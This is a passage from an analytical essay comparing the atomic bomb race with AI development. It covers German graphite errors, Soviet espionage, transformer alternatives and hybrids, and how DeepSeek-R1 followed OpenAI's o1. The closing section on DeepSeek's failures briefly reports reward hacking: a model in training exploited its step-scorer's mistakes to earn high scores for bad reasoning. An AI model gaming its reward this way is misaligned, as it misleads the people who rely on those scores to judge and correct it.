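Historians disagree about how much of it is true. Werner Heisenberg, the project's most famous physicist, later blamed air between Bothe's graphite blocks. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, simulated the experiment and found that even 1 per cent of air would have more than doubled the absorption, so there can't have been much. They think Bothe's reading was about 20 per cent too high because he copied an inaccurate older figure, which Fermi also used,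 and they consider copying it his most important avoidable mistake. Bothe's graphite also contained traces of an impurity that absorbs neutrons, but he ruled that out and blamed the carbon. They think it unfair to fault him for this, because another physicist's test had found none of the impurity in graphite of this kind, and nobody yet understood how it could vanish when Bothe burned a sample to check. Rudolf Peierls, a physicist who worked on the Allied bomb, took a similar view in a passage quoted in *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020), but added that Fermi's group, in the same situation, guessed that purer graphite would do better.

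The Germans learned of the impurity in April 1941, three months after Bothe's experiment, when Wilhelm Hanle, a physicist in Göttingen, reported it. When the German army reviewed the project in February 1942, it acknowledged the impurity but said that making purer carbon was practically impossible. Graphite is made from coke, which Germany badly needed for steel. By then the army had suffered its first great defeat, outside Moscow, and would support only research certain to be useful soon. It handed the project to a civilian ministry. Park and colleagues conclude that Germany gave up graphite because it could not make graphite good enough, and that the decision was reasonable.

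They also show how close the Americans came to the same decision. Fermi ran almost the same test as Bothe within two weeks of him and found the result equally puzzling. Szilard suspected the true explanation, but a manufacturer told him that removing the impurity would take more research than the company wanted to do. The Americans succeeded only after physicists found a Pennsylvania company with an unusually pure raw material in the winter of 1941–42, and the government took over the capacity of the largest graphite manufacturer. Fermi's team achieved the first chain reaction in December 1942. The figure that Szilard had persuaded Fermi to withhold was close to the modern value for pure carbon, but almost certainly by accident.

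Keeping the graphite measurement secret probably mattered less than Aschenbrenner suggests. Publishing it would have suggested to Germany that carbon itself was not the problem and that purer graphite was worth paying for. But Hanle's work already pointed that way, and publication would not have given Germany the right coke. Still, Park and colleagues cannot rule out that the German army would have tried harder if it had known that a serious rival believed in graphite.

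Graphite was only one of the German project's difficulties. In June 1942 the physicists told the armaments minister, Albert Speer, that with their resources they could not build a bomb in less than three to five years, according to the introduction to German History in Documents and Images' *Heimlich aufgezeichnete Unterhaltungen deutscher Kernphysiker auf Farm Hall (6./7. August 1945)*. The project involved about a hundred scientists scattered over several cities, according to The New York Review of Books. About 130,000 people worked on the Manhattan Project, according to Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*. Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, argues that Germany's failure to reach industrial production mattered far more than whether Heisenberg fully understood chain reactions. Some historians suggest that the physicists shied away from making progress at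 all.

### What success gave away

From July 1945 the British held ten German physicists, including Heisenberg, for six months at Farm Hall, an English manor house, and secretly recorded their conversations. The physicists had believed they were far ahead of the Allies, and the news of Hiroshima on 6 August astounded them, according to *Bomb Apologetics*, an article in *Physics Today*. One of them, Horst Korsching, said that the Americans were evidently capable of cooperation "on a tremendous scale" and that this would have been impossible in Germany. Another physicist shouted at him for saying so, according to *Excerpt from the Declassified Transcripts of Secretly Recorded Conversations at Farm Hall*.

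A little more than a week later, Heisenberg gave his colleagues a largely correct explanation of how the bomb worked. Historians still argue about whether he had misunderstood it throughout the war or had never tried hard to work it out. Peierls thought that the Germans had never carefully estimated how much material a bomb needed, and so overestimated it. Either way, the physicists had the necessary training all along, and in August they learned that there was an answer to find. This is a particularly clean example of an existence proof, since they were prisoners and could not consult a spy or visit a laboratory. But they worked out only the principle in that week, and would still have needed the factories to build a bomb.

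In August 1945, just after the bombings, the American government published an official account by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth, now known as the Smyth Report. The bombings had shown that an atomic bomb could be built, and the report revealed which methods of producing the materials had worked. A country starting its own programme no longer had to pursue several methods at once. In the simple model, this kind of hint raises the share of remaining approaches that work.

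Publishing so much was less reckless than it sounds. Wellerstein explains that the report included so much physics because physicists around the world already knew most of it or could work it out. It left out the difficult parts, such as the chemistry, the metallurgy and the construction of the plants. A rival could learn from the published part of the recipe what to aim for, but the secret part would have saved it years of trouble.

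### Four years, then seven

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, 49 months after the American test, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019). Many Western politicians and officers had expected it to take much longer, according to a New York Review of Books review of historian David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb*. Britain followed in October 1952, more than seven years after the Americans.

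Soviet spies did help. They learned in September 1941 that Britain had decided to build a bomb, and Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, later passed on a description of the American design. Igor Kurchatov, who directed the Soviet research, wrote that the intelligence let his team skip many laborious stages. He couldn't tell his colleagues where it came from, so he suggested promising ideas in seminars and let them do the research. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995) reports Holloway's estimate that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence about the American one. By that estimate, espionage saved one and a half to three and a half years, and without it the American lead would have been five and a half to seven and a half years. The estimate is a judgment about something that never happened, and historians identified a fourth spy in the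 project only in 2019, so they may not yet know everything the Soviet scientists received.

For years the Soviet leaders got little benefit from what their spies sent. Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected that the reports were a trick to make the Soviet Union waste money on a dead end. A stolen recipe is of limited use to somebody who can't tell whether it will work. The bombing of Hiroshima showed that an atomic bomb could be built. Stalin then told Kurchatov to ask for whatever he liked, and by 1950 the Central Intelligence Agency estimated that up to 460,000 people were working on the Soviet programme.

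Much of the four-year lead was therefore time spent building. The United States took a little under three years to go from deciding to build full-scale plants to its first test. The Soviet Union started its full-scale effort only after Hiroshima and took four years, even though it had a description of the bomb. If Stalin had believed his spies in 1942 and been able to spare the resources during the war, the lead could have been much shorter.

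Britain's delay also suggests that a lack of secret knowledge was not the main obstacle. British scientists had started the first project to design an atomic bomb and then worked inside the Manhattan Project, so they knew a great deal about how to build one. Britain still finished three years after the Soviet Union. It had begun its own post-war programme later and with less money.

The atomic bomb supports Bostrom's claim that several routes can lead to the same place. At least four of the seven ways of separating uranium eventually proved useful, and plutonium provided another route. But having many routes doesn't guarantee a short lead. The American lead lasted four years because each route required enormous factories. The value of negative knowledge is harder to establish. Kurchatov's testimony shows that good information saved work, but he was describing guidance about what to do at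 least as much as warnings about what to avoid. The graphite story, the usual example of a damaging false belief, is weaker evidence than people often assume.

The four-year lead did not give the United States a decisive strategic advantage either. It had nine bombs in 1946, thirteen in 1947 and fifty-six in 1948, too few to seriously threaten a country as large as the Soviet Union. Stalin knew this from Fuchs, and his negotiators took a hard line to show that the bomb did not intimidate them.

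### How far the comparison with AI goes

An AI company also needs scarce materials, but it can often rent computing power from someone who has already built a data centre, whereas no country could rent a plutonium plant in 1946. A large data centre takes a long time to build, but a follower that has one can begin training at once. Epoch AI assumes a training run takes three months, a small fraction of the time the Soviet Union spent on construction.

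Theft is also more useful in AI than it was for the bomb. Soviet agents obtained a description of a bomb, but the Soviet Union still had to build an industry to make one. A finished AI model, as Situational Awareness points out, is a large file, so a thief who copied it would have the product itself and would need only enough computers to run it.

There were also far fewer competitors. Only governments could build atomic bombs, and only two did in the first seven years. Neither sold bombs to the public, so rivals could not learn about them as customers. AI companies have more rivals and must show their product to people who might copy it. If there are as many routes to advanced AI as there were to the bomb, an AI developer should expect a lead of well under four years, unless training a frontier model comes to require facilities that only two or three organisations can build.

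## The transformer and its rivals: are there other ways to build such a model?

Researchers have tried many designs for language models because each takes only a new program, which can run on the same chips and learn from the same text. The builders of the atomic bomb, by contrast, needed a separate factory for each route. Some language model designs replace attention, the operation at the centre of the transformer. Others keep the transformer and change what it learns to predict.

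### How a transformer processes text

A transformer turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, often several thousand of them. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and in each layer attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector. The layer first computes a query q, a key k and a value v for every token, by multiplying its vector by three tables of learned numbers. It then multiplies the current token's query by the key of every token so far. A large product means that the other token matters for the current one. The layer turns the products into weights that add up to 1 and takes the weighted average of the values. For token t the result is

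Σᵢ aₜᵢ vᵢ, with aₜᵢ = exp(qₜ·kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(qₜ·kⱼ / √d),

where d is the length of the queries and keys, and the sums run over all tokens up to t. In "Anna missed the bus because she overslept", a trained model might give "Anna" a large weight when it processes "she". A small network then processes each token's vector separately, and the next layer repeats both steps. The model computes its probabilities for the next token from the last vector in the final layer.

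Transformers are fast to train because the whole text is already known, so the chips can work on all its tokens at once. But the number of comparisons between tokens grows with the square of the text's length. Each time a layer applies attention, it makes about half a million comparisons for a text of 1,000 tokens and about 50 million for a text of 10,000. The model must also keep the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory while it writes. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates that in a model with 7 billion parameters, one layer of ordinary attention can need 512 megabytes for a text of 32,000 tokens, while a newer kind of layer with a fixed-size memory needs only about one megabyte for a text of any length.

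### Networks with a fixed memory

Recurrent networks are older than transformers. They read one token at a time and keep a summary of everything so far, called the state, which they update at each step. The state stays the same size, so a text twice as long takes only twice as much computation. But the network may lose details that matter later, and the older kinds are slow to train because each step must wait for the previous one to finish. The most successful of the older kinds was the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which dates from 1997.

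In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI compared LSTMs with transformers in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a text about as well as the transformers did. But the LSTMs' predictions stopped improving within the first hundred tokens, while the transformers' predictions continued to improve as the preceding text grew longer.

Newer recurrent designs avoid the slow training by making each update linear: the new state is the old state multiplied by one quantity, plus another. Two such updates in a row can be combined into one of the same form. A chip can therefore combine steps 1 and 2 while it combines steps 3 and 4, then merge the results, and get through 1,000 steps in about ten rounds. Mamba, a state-space model published in late 2023, works this way. State-space models borrow their mathematics from the study of physical systems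 that change over time. In Mamba, each token affects how much of the old state the model keeps and how much new information it adds.

Linear attention reaches a similar design by simplifying the transformer. Its state is a table of numbers S. For each token the layer adds the product of the value and the key to the table, and it reads the table with the query:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ, output = Sₜqₜ = Σᵢ (kᵢ·qₜ) vᵢ.

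The output is again a weighted sum of values, but without the exponential that lets ordinary attention concentrate on a few tokens. The table also has limited room. If the keys are 100 numbers long, at most 100 can be entirely distinct, and after that the stored values start to mix. Gated DeltaNet, a refinement that several companies use, gradually fades old content and partly erases what it has stored under a similar key before writing something new.

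### How much the transformer saved

According to an influential estimate, better methods made language model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which methods were responsible. They removed modern improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together reduced it by less than a factor of ten.

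Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers and LSTMs of several sizes. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformers to reach a fairly low standard of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. The compute-efficiency factor k therefore grew with scale. By extending the trend, they estimated that replacing LSTMs with an early kind of transformer gave a factor of about 77 at the amounts of compute common in 2017, and 352 at those of 2023. A second change also saved more at larger scale: developers learned to divide their compute better between a bigger model and more training text, which saved a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes make up 88 per cent of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

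The figure of 352 is a long extrapolation, since the researchers' largest model had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a leading model. When they varied the difference between the two trends by a quarter in either direction, the two changes still accounted for most of the progress, but the exact factors are sensitive to that difference. They also used a plain LSTM of the kind available in 2012 and found little published advice on how to enlarge one. The field has spent years learning how to enlarge transformers, and similar effort might have improved the LSTM results.

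The result affects Aschenbrenner's case for secrecy, because his estimate that methods improve about threefold each year is close to the rate Gundlach and colleagues question. If most of the gain comes from methods that work best at large scale, they help a developer with little compute much less, and a stolen recipe would be most useful to a thief with many chips.

Recurrent networks have also improved since. Merrill and colleagues trained transformers and networks made only of Gated DeltaNet layers on the same data, at sizes up to about a billion parameters. The recurrent networks made slightly better predictions for the same compute, and there was no statistically significant difference in how fast the two kinds improved with scale. Recurrence in general seems not to have been a dead end, though the LSTM may have been. Engineers returned to an approach that most of the field had dropped,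 as they did with the Manhattan Project's centrifuge.

### Hybrids

Recurrent layers still have trouble copying a passage exactly or finding one detail in a long text, so most developers who use them add some attention layers. *Every Attention Matters* (2025) reports that, at equal training compute, such mixtures consistently predicted text better than attention alone. With a large training budget, one attention layer for every seven recurrent ones was enough.

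The most careful large comparison is by Merrill and colleagues, most of them at the Allen Institute for AI. They took Olmo 3, an open transformer with about 7 billion parameters, and replaced three-quarters of its attention layers with Gated DeltaNet. The replaced layers had looked back over only the last few thousand tokens. Both models trained on about 6 trillion tokens. The hybrid reached the transformer's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, with 49 per cent fewer tokens, and predicted web text equally well with 35 per cent fewer. The table gives scores after pretraining and after mid-training, a further stage on selected data.

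| Test | Transformer, pretraining | Hybrid, pretraining | Transformer, mid-training | Hybrid, mid-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23.3 | 27.0 | 59.8 | 61.2 |
| Programming | 19.6 | 17.1 | 32.1 | 32.9 |
| Science, multiple choice | 64.0 | 67.4 | 67.3 | 70.9 |
| General questions | 68.5 | 66.8 | 71.3 | 73.6 |
| MMLU Pro, a harder MMLU | 31.2 | 35.7 | 36.6 | 43.1 |

The later scores make the hybrid look somewhat better than it is, because the two models also differed in their mid-training. For the hybrid, Merrill and colleagues doubled the batch size, for example, and merged the results of two runs. The comparison after pretraining is cleaner, and there the hybrid was worse than the transformer at programming and general questions.

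It is also unclear whether the hybrid's saving in tokens grows with scale. Merrill and colleagues project that the hybrid would need 1.3 times fewer tokens than a transformer at 1 billion parameters and 1.9 times fewer at 70 billion. But at 10²² FLOP the projected difference in accuracy is so uncertain that the transformer could be ahead. Their firmest statistical result is a fixed advantage in learning from each token, which would make the hybrid more like the improved icebox in the earlier comparison than the refrigerator.

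Hybrids are already in wide commercial use. In *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) classified 58 releases whose architecture is public. Hybrids made up none of the 6 releases from 2022 and 2023, 9 of the 25 from 2024 and 2025, and 17 of the 27 from 2026. Their definition of a hybrid includes models that only mix different kinds of attention. Of the eleven leading open-weight models they examined in September 2026, all use some form of attention and five also have recurrent layers. Those five include Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, and Alibaba's largest Qwen3.8, with 2.4 trillion. The purely recurrent or convolutional models that *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) reviews, including the original Mamba, have fewer than 15 billion parameters. Such counts leave out the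 leading closed models, so they would miss any secret architecture their developers use.

### Predicting something else

A diffusion language model is trained to fill in tokens that the developer has hidden at random in a text. To write, it starts with a row of blanks, fills in the tokens it predicts with the highest probability rather than going from left to right, and repeats until no blanks remain. It can fill in many tokens at once, so it can be very fast. In 2025 Chinese researchers released LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, and reported that it performed about as well as Meta's Llama 3 model of the same size. They also trained diffusion models and ordinary language models on the same data, with compute budgets of up to 10²³ FLOP, and found comparable results on six tasks. The American company Inception sells diffusion models under the name Mercury, but the best-known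 chatbots still write one token after another.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, proposes a bigger change, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). One network turns the visible part of a video into a vector, and another predicts the vector of the hidden part. Because the model doesn't predict each pixel, it can ignore details such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind. The training method has to prevent the first network from giving everything the same vector, which would make prediction easy but useless. Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025), with 1.2 billion parameters, learned from more than a million hours of video. After a further 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan how a robot arm should pick up unfamiliar objects. It would be hard to compare JEPA with a language model at equal compute, because the two learn from different data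 and do different tasks.

### Separate routes or interchangeable parts?

LLaDA and V-JEPA 2 are transformers with a different training task, so they are not rivals to the transformer in the way Mamba is. Nearly all these designs learn by gradient descent, the gradual correction of parameters described earlier, and run on the same kinds of chips. Those that handle language also learn from much the same text, so the transformer, the hybrid and Mamba would all be held back if the supply of text ran out. JEPA would be less affected because it learns from video. It is the best candidate here for a separate route, but also the furthest from matching what language models can do.

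Developers treat many of the other designs as parts to combine or swap. MiniMax first used a hybrid with recurrent layers, went back to full attention, and then switched to a design in which each token attends to only a selection of earlier ones. Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3-Flash combines a recurrent layer that Moonshot AI invented with a kind of selective attention that DeepSeek invented. Tan and colleagues describe methods that turn a finished transformer into a hybrid, so a developer doesn't have to start again to make such a change. The developer trains recurrent layers to imitate the attention layers they will replace, works out which attention layers matter most to the model's performance, and then trains the new model on the old one's outputs. Choosing which attention layers to keep takes some skill, since there are more than 10 million ways to keep 8 out of 32. *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid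 Attention Models* (2026) treats this choice as a search for the combination that performs best after further training.

There is also evidence that different networks learn similar representations of data. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that this similarity grows as networks become more capable, even when they differ in architecture, training task and type of data. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which people see only the shadows of real things. Pictures and text are like two sets of shadows, and a network that learns enough from either may recover the same reality behind them.

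Huh and colleagues tested this by comparing which items a network treats as similar. Suppose there are 1,000 pictures. For each one, the researcher lists the ten pictures whose vectors are nearest to it in one network and the ten nearest in the other, and counts how many are on both lists. For unrelated networks, about 1 per cent of each list would match. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on a range of tasks agreed with one another more than the weak ones did. Huh and colleagues also used captioned pictures from Wikipedia to compare how language models arranged the captions with how vision models arranged the pictures. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more it agreed with the vision models. The researchers suggest that few ways of representing the world are good enough for many tasks at once, so capable models have little room to differ.

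Later tests support a weaker version. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some measures of similarity rise with the size of the networks even when the networks have nothing in common. Longer vectors resemble each other more by chance. Researchers also tend to report the best match between any two layers, and a pair of 48-layer networks has 2,304 possible matches, compared with 144 for a pair of 12-layer ones, so a high score by chance is more likely. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the data, so that pictures no longer matched their captions, and measuring how much similarity remained. After the correction, the networks still agreed about which items are close neighbours, but the trend toward a similar overall arrangement largely disappeared.

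In *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), Shi, Han and colleagues reply that the correction for choosing the best layer may itself have removed the trend, so the overall arrangement remains an open question. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but acknowledges that researchers disagree about what the networks are converging to.

Even the weaker version gives some reason to think that a rival with a different architecture could reach a similar result. It doesn't show that the architectures are independent routes, because similar training data could also make the networks alike. It also leaves open how much compute each architecture needs to get there, which determines how long a lead lasts.

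### Are language models a dead end?

Some prominent researchers think all these language models share a flaw that replacing their components won't fix. LeCun argues that text contains too little information about the physical world, and that a small child has taken in at least as much data through its eyes as the largest models have been trained on. He has also argued that errors accumulate. If each token has an independent chance e of ruining an answer, an answer of n tokens is right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is one in a thousand, this probability is 37 per cent for 1,000 tokens and less than 0.01 per cent for 10,000. The formula assumes that a model can't recover from an error, but models trained by reinforcement learning often detect a mistake and try again. Their success on long problems, including those of the International Mathematical Olympiad, is stronger evidence against this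 argument than against the one about the physical world.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, objects that language models learn to imitate what people say instead of learning from the consequences of their own actions. His criticism carries weight because he wrote "The Bitter Lesson", the classic argument that general methods with more compute win in the end. Developers have partly addressed his criticism by adding reinforcement learning, but their models generally stop learning once training ends.

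The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks language models fail when a task differs too much from their training data. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, he answers "Probably so". He would combine neural networks with other methods. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we're to AGI*, reports his main evidence, which is that Meta's Llama 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people and that models made absurd mistakes, such as drawing five hands when someone asked for three. Marcus said this in October 2025, so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. His favourite AI system, the protein model AlphaFold 3, is also an awkward example because it is a neural network that uses both attention and diffusion.

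On the other side, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in spring 2026 that the company was 70 to 80 per cent of the way to artificial general intelligence. According to Buntz, he said that new models had gone from doing about 20 per cent of a person's tasks to about 80 per cent, and that one had solved in twelve hours a problem that had stumped a physicist for some time. Brockman has an obvious interest in such claims and didn't name the physicist. A more useful example is an engineer on his team who could not get one model to do low-level systems programming but succeeded with a later version. Failures like those Marcus collects have often disappeared this way. But Brockman agrees that the models still struggle with some very basic tasks.

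Language models are plainly not a dead end for writing software or solving mathematics problems, but it is still uncertain whether they can learn to do everything a person can. The 2026 results don't settle that question, though they make Marcus's claim that progress was already fading look premature. The critics also disagree about what should replace language models, so if they are right, there are several candidate routes, none yet proven to work.

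A new route might not take long to find. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted t years has a t/(t + s) chance of lasting another s years. The transformer is nine years old, so the rule gives a 50 per cent chance of a comparable breakthrough within nine years and a 25 per cent chance within three. This estimate is very rough because it is based on a single interval. Alexander's other argument is stronger. Getting from the transformer to ChatGPT took five years, mostly because companies had to scale up, and they have now done so. Whoever finds the next paradigm could therefore use it at full scale quickly, but so could any large rival that learned of it.

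### An architecture as a secret

A developer with a secret hybrid would have only a modest advantage. Merrill and colleagues measured savings equivalent to a compute-efficiency factor of 1.5 to 2, so a rival could match the hybrid by using up to twice as much compute. If methods improve threefold each year, as Aschenbrenner assumed, the secret is worth five to seven months of progress. A developer that released its model's weights would also find the secret hard to keep, because anyone who downloads them can see the number and position of the attention layers.

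An architecture like the transformer would be a much stronger secret. If the estimate by Gundlach and colleagues is right, a rival still using LSTMs in 2023 would have needed 352 times as much compute to match the leader. They report that the compute behind notable models has grown about 4.1 times a year. At that rate, the rival would have needed more than four years to reach the leader's 2023 position, and the leader would have advanced further by then.

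Rivals might also overlook such an architecture. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method whose benefit grows with scale can look unimpressive in a small experiment, or even worse than the method it should replace. A rival with little compute could test the right idea and wrongly reject it. Epoch AI notes that modern transformer-based language models came from OpenAI and Google, which could afford large experiments.

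Google published the transformer in June 2017, so we can't learn from its history how long a company could have kept it secret. OpenAI trained its first GPT model on the design within a year, but that shows only how fast a rival can use a published method. Researchers had been adding attention, the transformer's main component, to recurrent networks since 2014, so others might soon have tried attention without the recurrence. Mamba's inventors started from different mathematics and did not finish their design until 2023, but by then they had the transformer's performance as a target.

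## Reasoning models: from OpenAI's o1 to DeepSeek-R1

Unlike Google with the transformer, OpenAI did not publish the method behind its o1 model, yet several rivals released similar models within months. One of them, the Chinese company DeepSeek, then described in detail how it had trained its own, so outsiders can compare what OpenAI revealed with what DeepSeek had to work out.

### What OpenAI showed and what it withheld

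A language model usually does better on a hard problem if it writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Each extra token gives the model another pass through its layers, and the model can use what it has already written, much as a person uses scratch paper. Earlier models wrote short chains and rarely went back to correct a mistake. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, which it had trained to write long chains, and released an early version called o1-preview.

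Much of the evidence came from the AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that, with a single attempt at each problem, GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, solved 9.3 per cent of the 2024 exam, o1-preview 44.6 per cent and the full o1, then unreleased, 74.4 per cent.

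The announcement also gave rivals some hints. OpenAI said it had trained the chain of thought with large-scale reinforcement learning. Its charts showed accuracy rising steadily as the company used more compute for that training or let the model think longer. It published a few chains of thought, so readers could see the model try an approach, notice an error and start again. Rivals therefore knew roughly what to build and had reason to expect that more compute would keep helping.

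OpenAI withheld almost everything else, including how it rewarded the model, which problems the model practised on and how much compute the training took. Customers saw only a summary of the chains of thought behind their answers. OpenAI said it had weighed several factors in deciding this, including user experience, the chance to monitor the model's thinking and "competitive advantage". Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, found it frustrating that customers had to pay for tokens they couldn't read. But a rival that could read those tokens could also train a model on them, and that model would learn much more about how to reason than it would from final answers alone.

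### How long the lead lasted

DeepSeek let the public try a preview of its reasoning model on 20 November 2024. Alibaba's Qwen team followed eight days later with QwQ-32B-Preview, which anyone could download, and Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking on 19 December. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, with its weights, and Moonshot AI released Kimi k1.5 on the same day.

The length of OpenAI's lead depends on which events one counts from and to.

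| Start | End | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | DeepSeek opens its preview to the public, 20 November | 69 days |
| OpenAI releases o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | Alibaba publishes the weights of a model that beats o1-preview on the AIME, 28 November | 77 days |
| OpenAI reports the full o1's score on the AIME, 12 September 2024 | DeepSeek releases R1, which beats that score, 20 January 2025 | 130 days |
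| OpenAI releases an improved o1, 17 December 2024 | DeepSeek releases R1, which equals it on the AIME, 20 January 2025 | 34 days |

The followers had caught up in mathematics more than in anything else. Alibaba's preview solved 50 per cent of the AIME problems, more than o1-preview, but scored 54.5 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, where o1-preview scored 73.3. R1 came closer to the improved o1, scoring 79.8 per cent to o1's 79.2 on the AIME and 71.5 to 75.7 on GPQA Diamond. It was far behind on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, with 30.1 to o1's 47.0. DeepSeek trained R1 before the 2025 AIME problems existed, and R1 solved 75 per cent of them, while o1 solved 80.

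All four figures start from OpenAI's public announcement, but OpenAI must have had the method earlier. Press reports in November 2023 described an OpenAI project on mathematical reasoning called Q*, and later reports identified it as a forerunner of o1. If OpenAI's lead started then, it lasted about a year before DeepSeek's preview. A government worried about what a company might do with an unreleased model should care about that year rather than the ten weeks that matter to a customer choosing between products.

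Release dates can also make followers look slower than they were. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic rebuilt reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement. Anthropic did not release one until 24 February 2025, 165 days after the announcement. If the rumour is true, most of that delay was not spent working out OpenAI's method.

On 20 December 2024, a month before R1, OpenAI announced o1's successor, o3, which solved 96.7 per cent of the same AIME problems. DeepSeek had matched o1 in mathematics but had not caught up with OpenAI.

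### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek began with V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for any one token. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how they first turned it into a reasoning model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, without showing it any examples of good reasoning. Each round of training had four steps:

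1. The model received a question with a known answer and wrote 16 separate attempts, each consisting of a chain of thought and a final answer.
2. A program checked every attempt. In mathematics it compared the final answer with the correct one, and in programming it ran the code on test cases. A correct attempt earned a reward of 1 and an incorrect one 0. There was a further reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right places.
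3. The program compared each reward with the others in the same group of 16.
4. Training made the tokens in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse attempts less likely.

The third step gives the method its name, group relative policy optimization. If the rewards in a group are r₁ to r_G, the score of attempt i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation.

Suppose four attempts earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5 and every reward is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5 and the scores are +1, −1, −1 and +1. If only one attempt in 16 is correct, it scores about +3.9 and the others about −0.26 each, so a rare success has a large effect on the model. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing about how to solve that question.

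The starting model must therefore sometimes succeed. If it has a 15.6 per cent chance of solving a problem, 93 per cent of groups of 16 attempts will contain at least one success. If its chance is one in a thousand, only 1.6 per cent of groups will, and nearly all the compute is wasted.

In the fourth step, the training program maximises the average over the group of

min( ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ ) − βD.

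Here ρᵢ is the attempt's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. The clip function keeps this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so that a good attempt stops changing the model once it is sufficiently more likely. D measures how far the model has moved from an earlier version of itself, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. A company can publish the formula and still keep its choice of ε secret. Researchers often use about 0.2, but DeepSeek set it to 10 in the first round of reinforcement learning for R1. Guo and colleagues warn that too low a value stops many tokens from contributing to training and too high a value can make training unstable.

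Before training, V3-Base solved 15.6 per cent of the AIME problems. After 10,400 rounds of 32 questions each, R1-Zero solved 77.9 per cent. Its chains of thought had grown much longer, though the training did not reward length. Words such as "mistake", "check" and "wait" became five to seven times as common. The model hardly used "wait" early in training, used it occasionally between rounds 4,000 and 7,000, and far more after round 8,000, as it learned to stop and reconsider.

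R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek built R1 in further stages. It trained V3-Base on a few thousand readable examples, applied reinforcement learning, trained it on about 800,000 selected answers and applied reinforcement learning again. These stages raised the score on AlpacaEval, a test of how well a model answers general requests, from 24.7 to 87.6. But R1-Zero's simpler training had already brought the score on the AIME mathematics test to 77.9. The readable examples at first lowered that score to 59.0, and the finished R1 reached only 79.8.

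Training the two models was also quick, taking about 278 hours on 512 chips, or less than twelve days. Guo and colleagues put the cost at $294,000, including preparing examples but not V3-Base or the failed experiments. A follower that already had a strong base model could skip the three months that Epoch AI allows for a full training run. DeepSeek released V3 only in December 2024, so waiting for a base model may explain some of the 130 days. DeepSeek must have spent most of the rest finding out what worked.

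### What failed

DeepSeek also published some of its failures, including its attempt to use a process reward model, a second model that scores every step of the reasoning. OpenAI researchers had reported good results with step-by-step scoring in 2023, and many outsiders guessed that o1 depended on it. Guo and colleagues found it hard to say where one step ends and the next begins, and harder to tell whether a step is right before seeing where it leads. People were too slow to label enough steps, and models labelled them badly. The model in training also learned to exploit the scorer's mistakes, earning high scores for bad reasoning.

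DeepSeek's researchers also tried Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible continuations and spends more effort on the promising ones. AlphaGo had used it to beat the best human Go players. But a Go player chooses among at most a few hundred moves, while a text can continue in vastly more ways. The search therefore needs a second network to estimate which partial answers are worth pursuing, and the researchers could not train one that was good enough.

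The third and most instructive disappointment involved small models. DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on two models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and neither improved meaningfully on the AIME. Both started to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. The method worked only when the researchers moved to models with 32 billion parameters or more. A company without enough chips to train models that large might have given up on the right idea, as Gundlach and colleagues warned.

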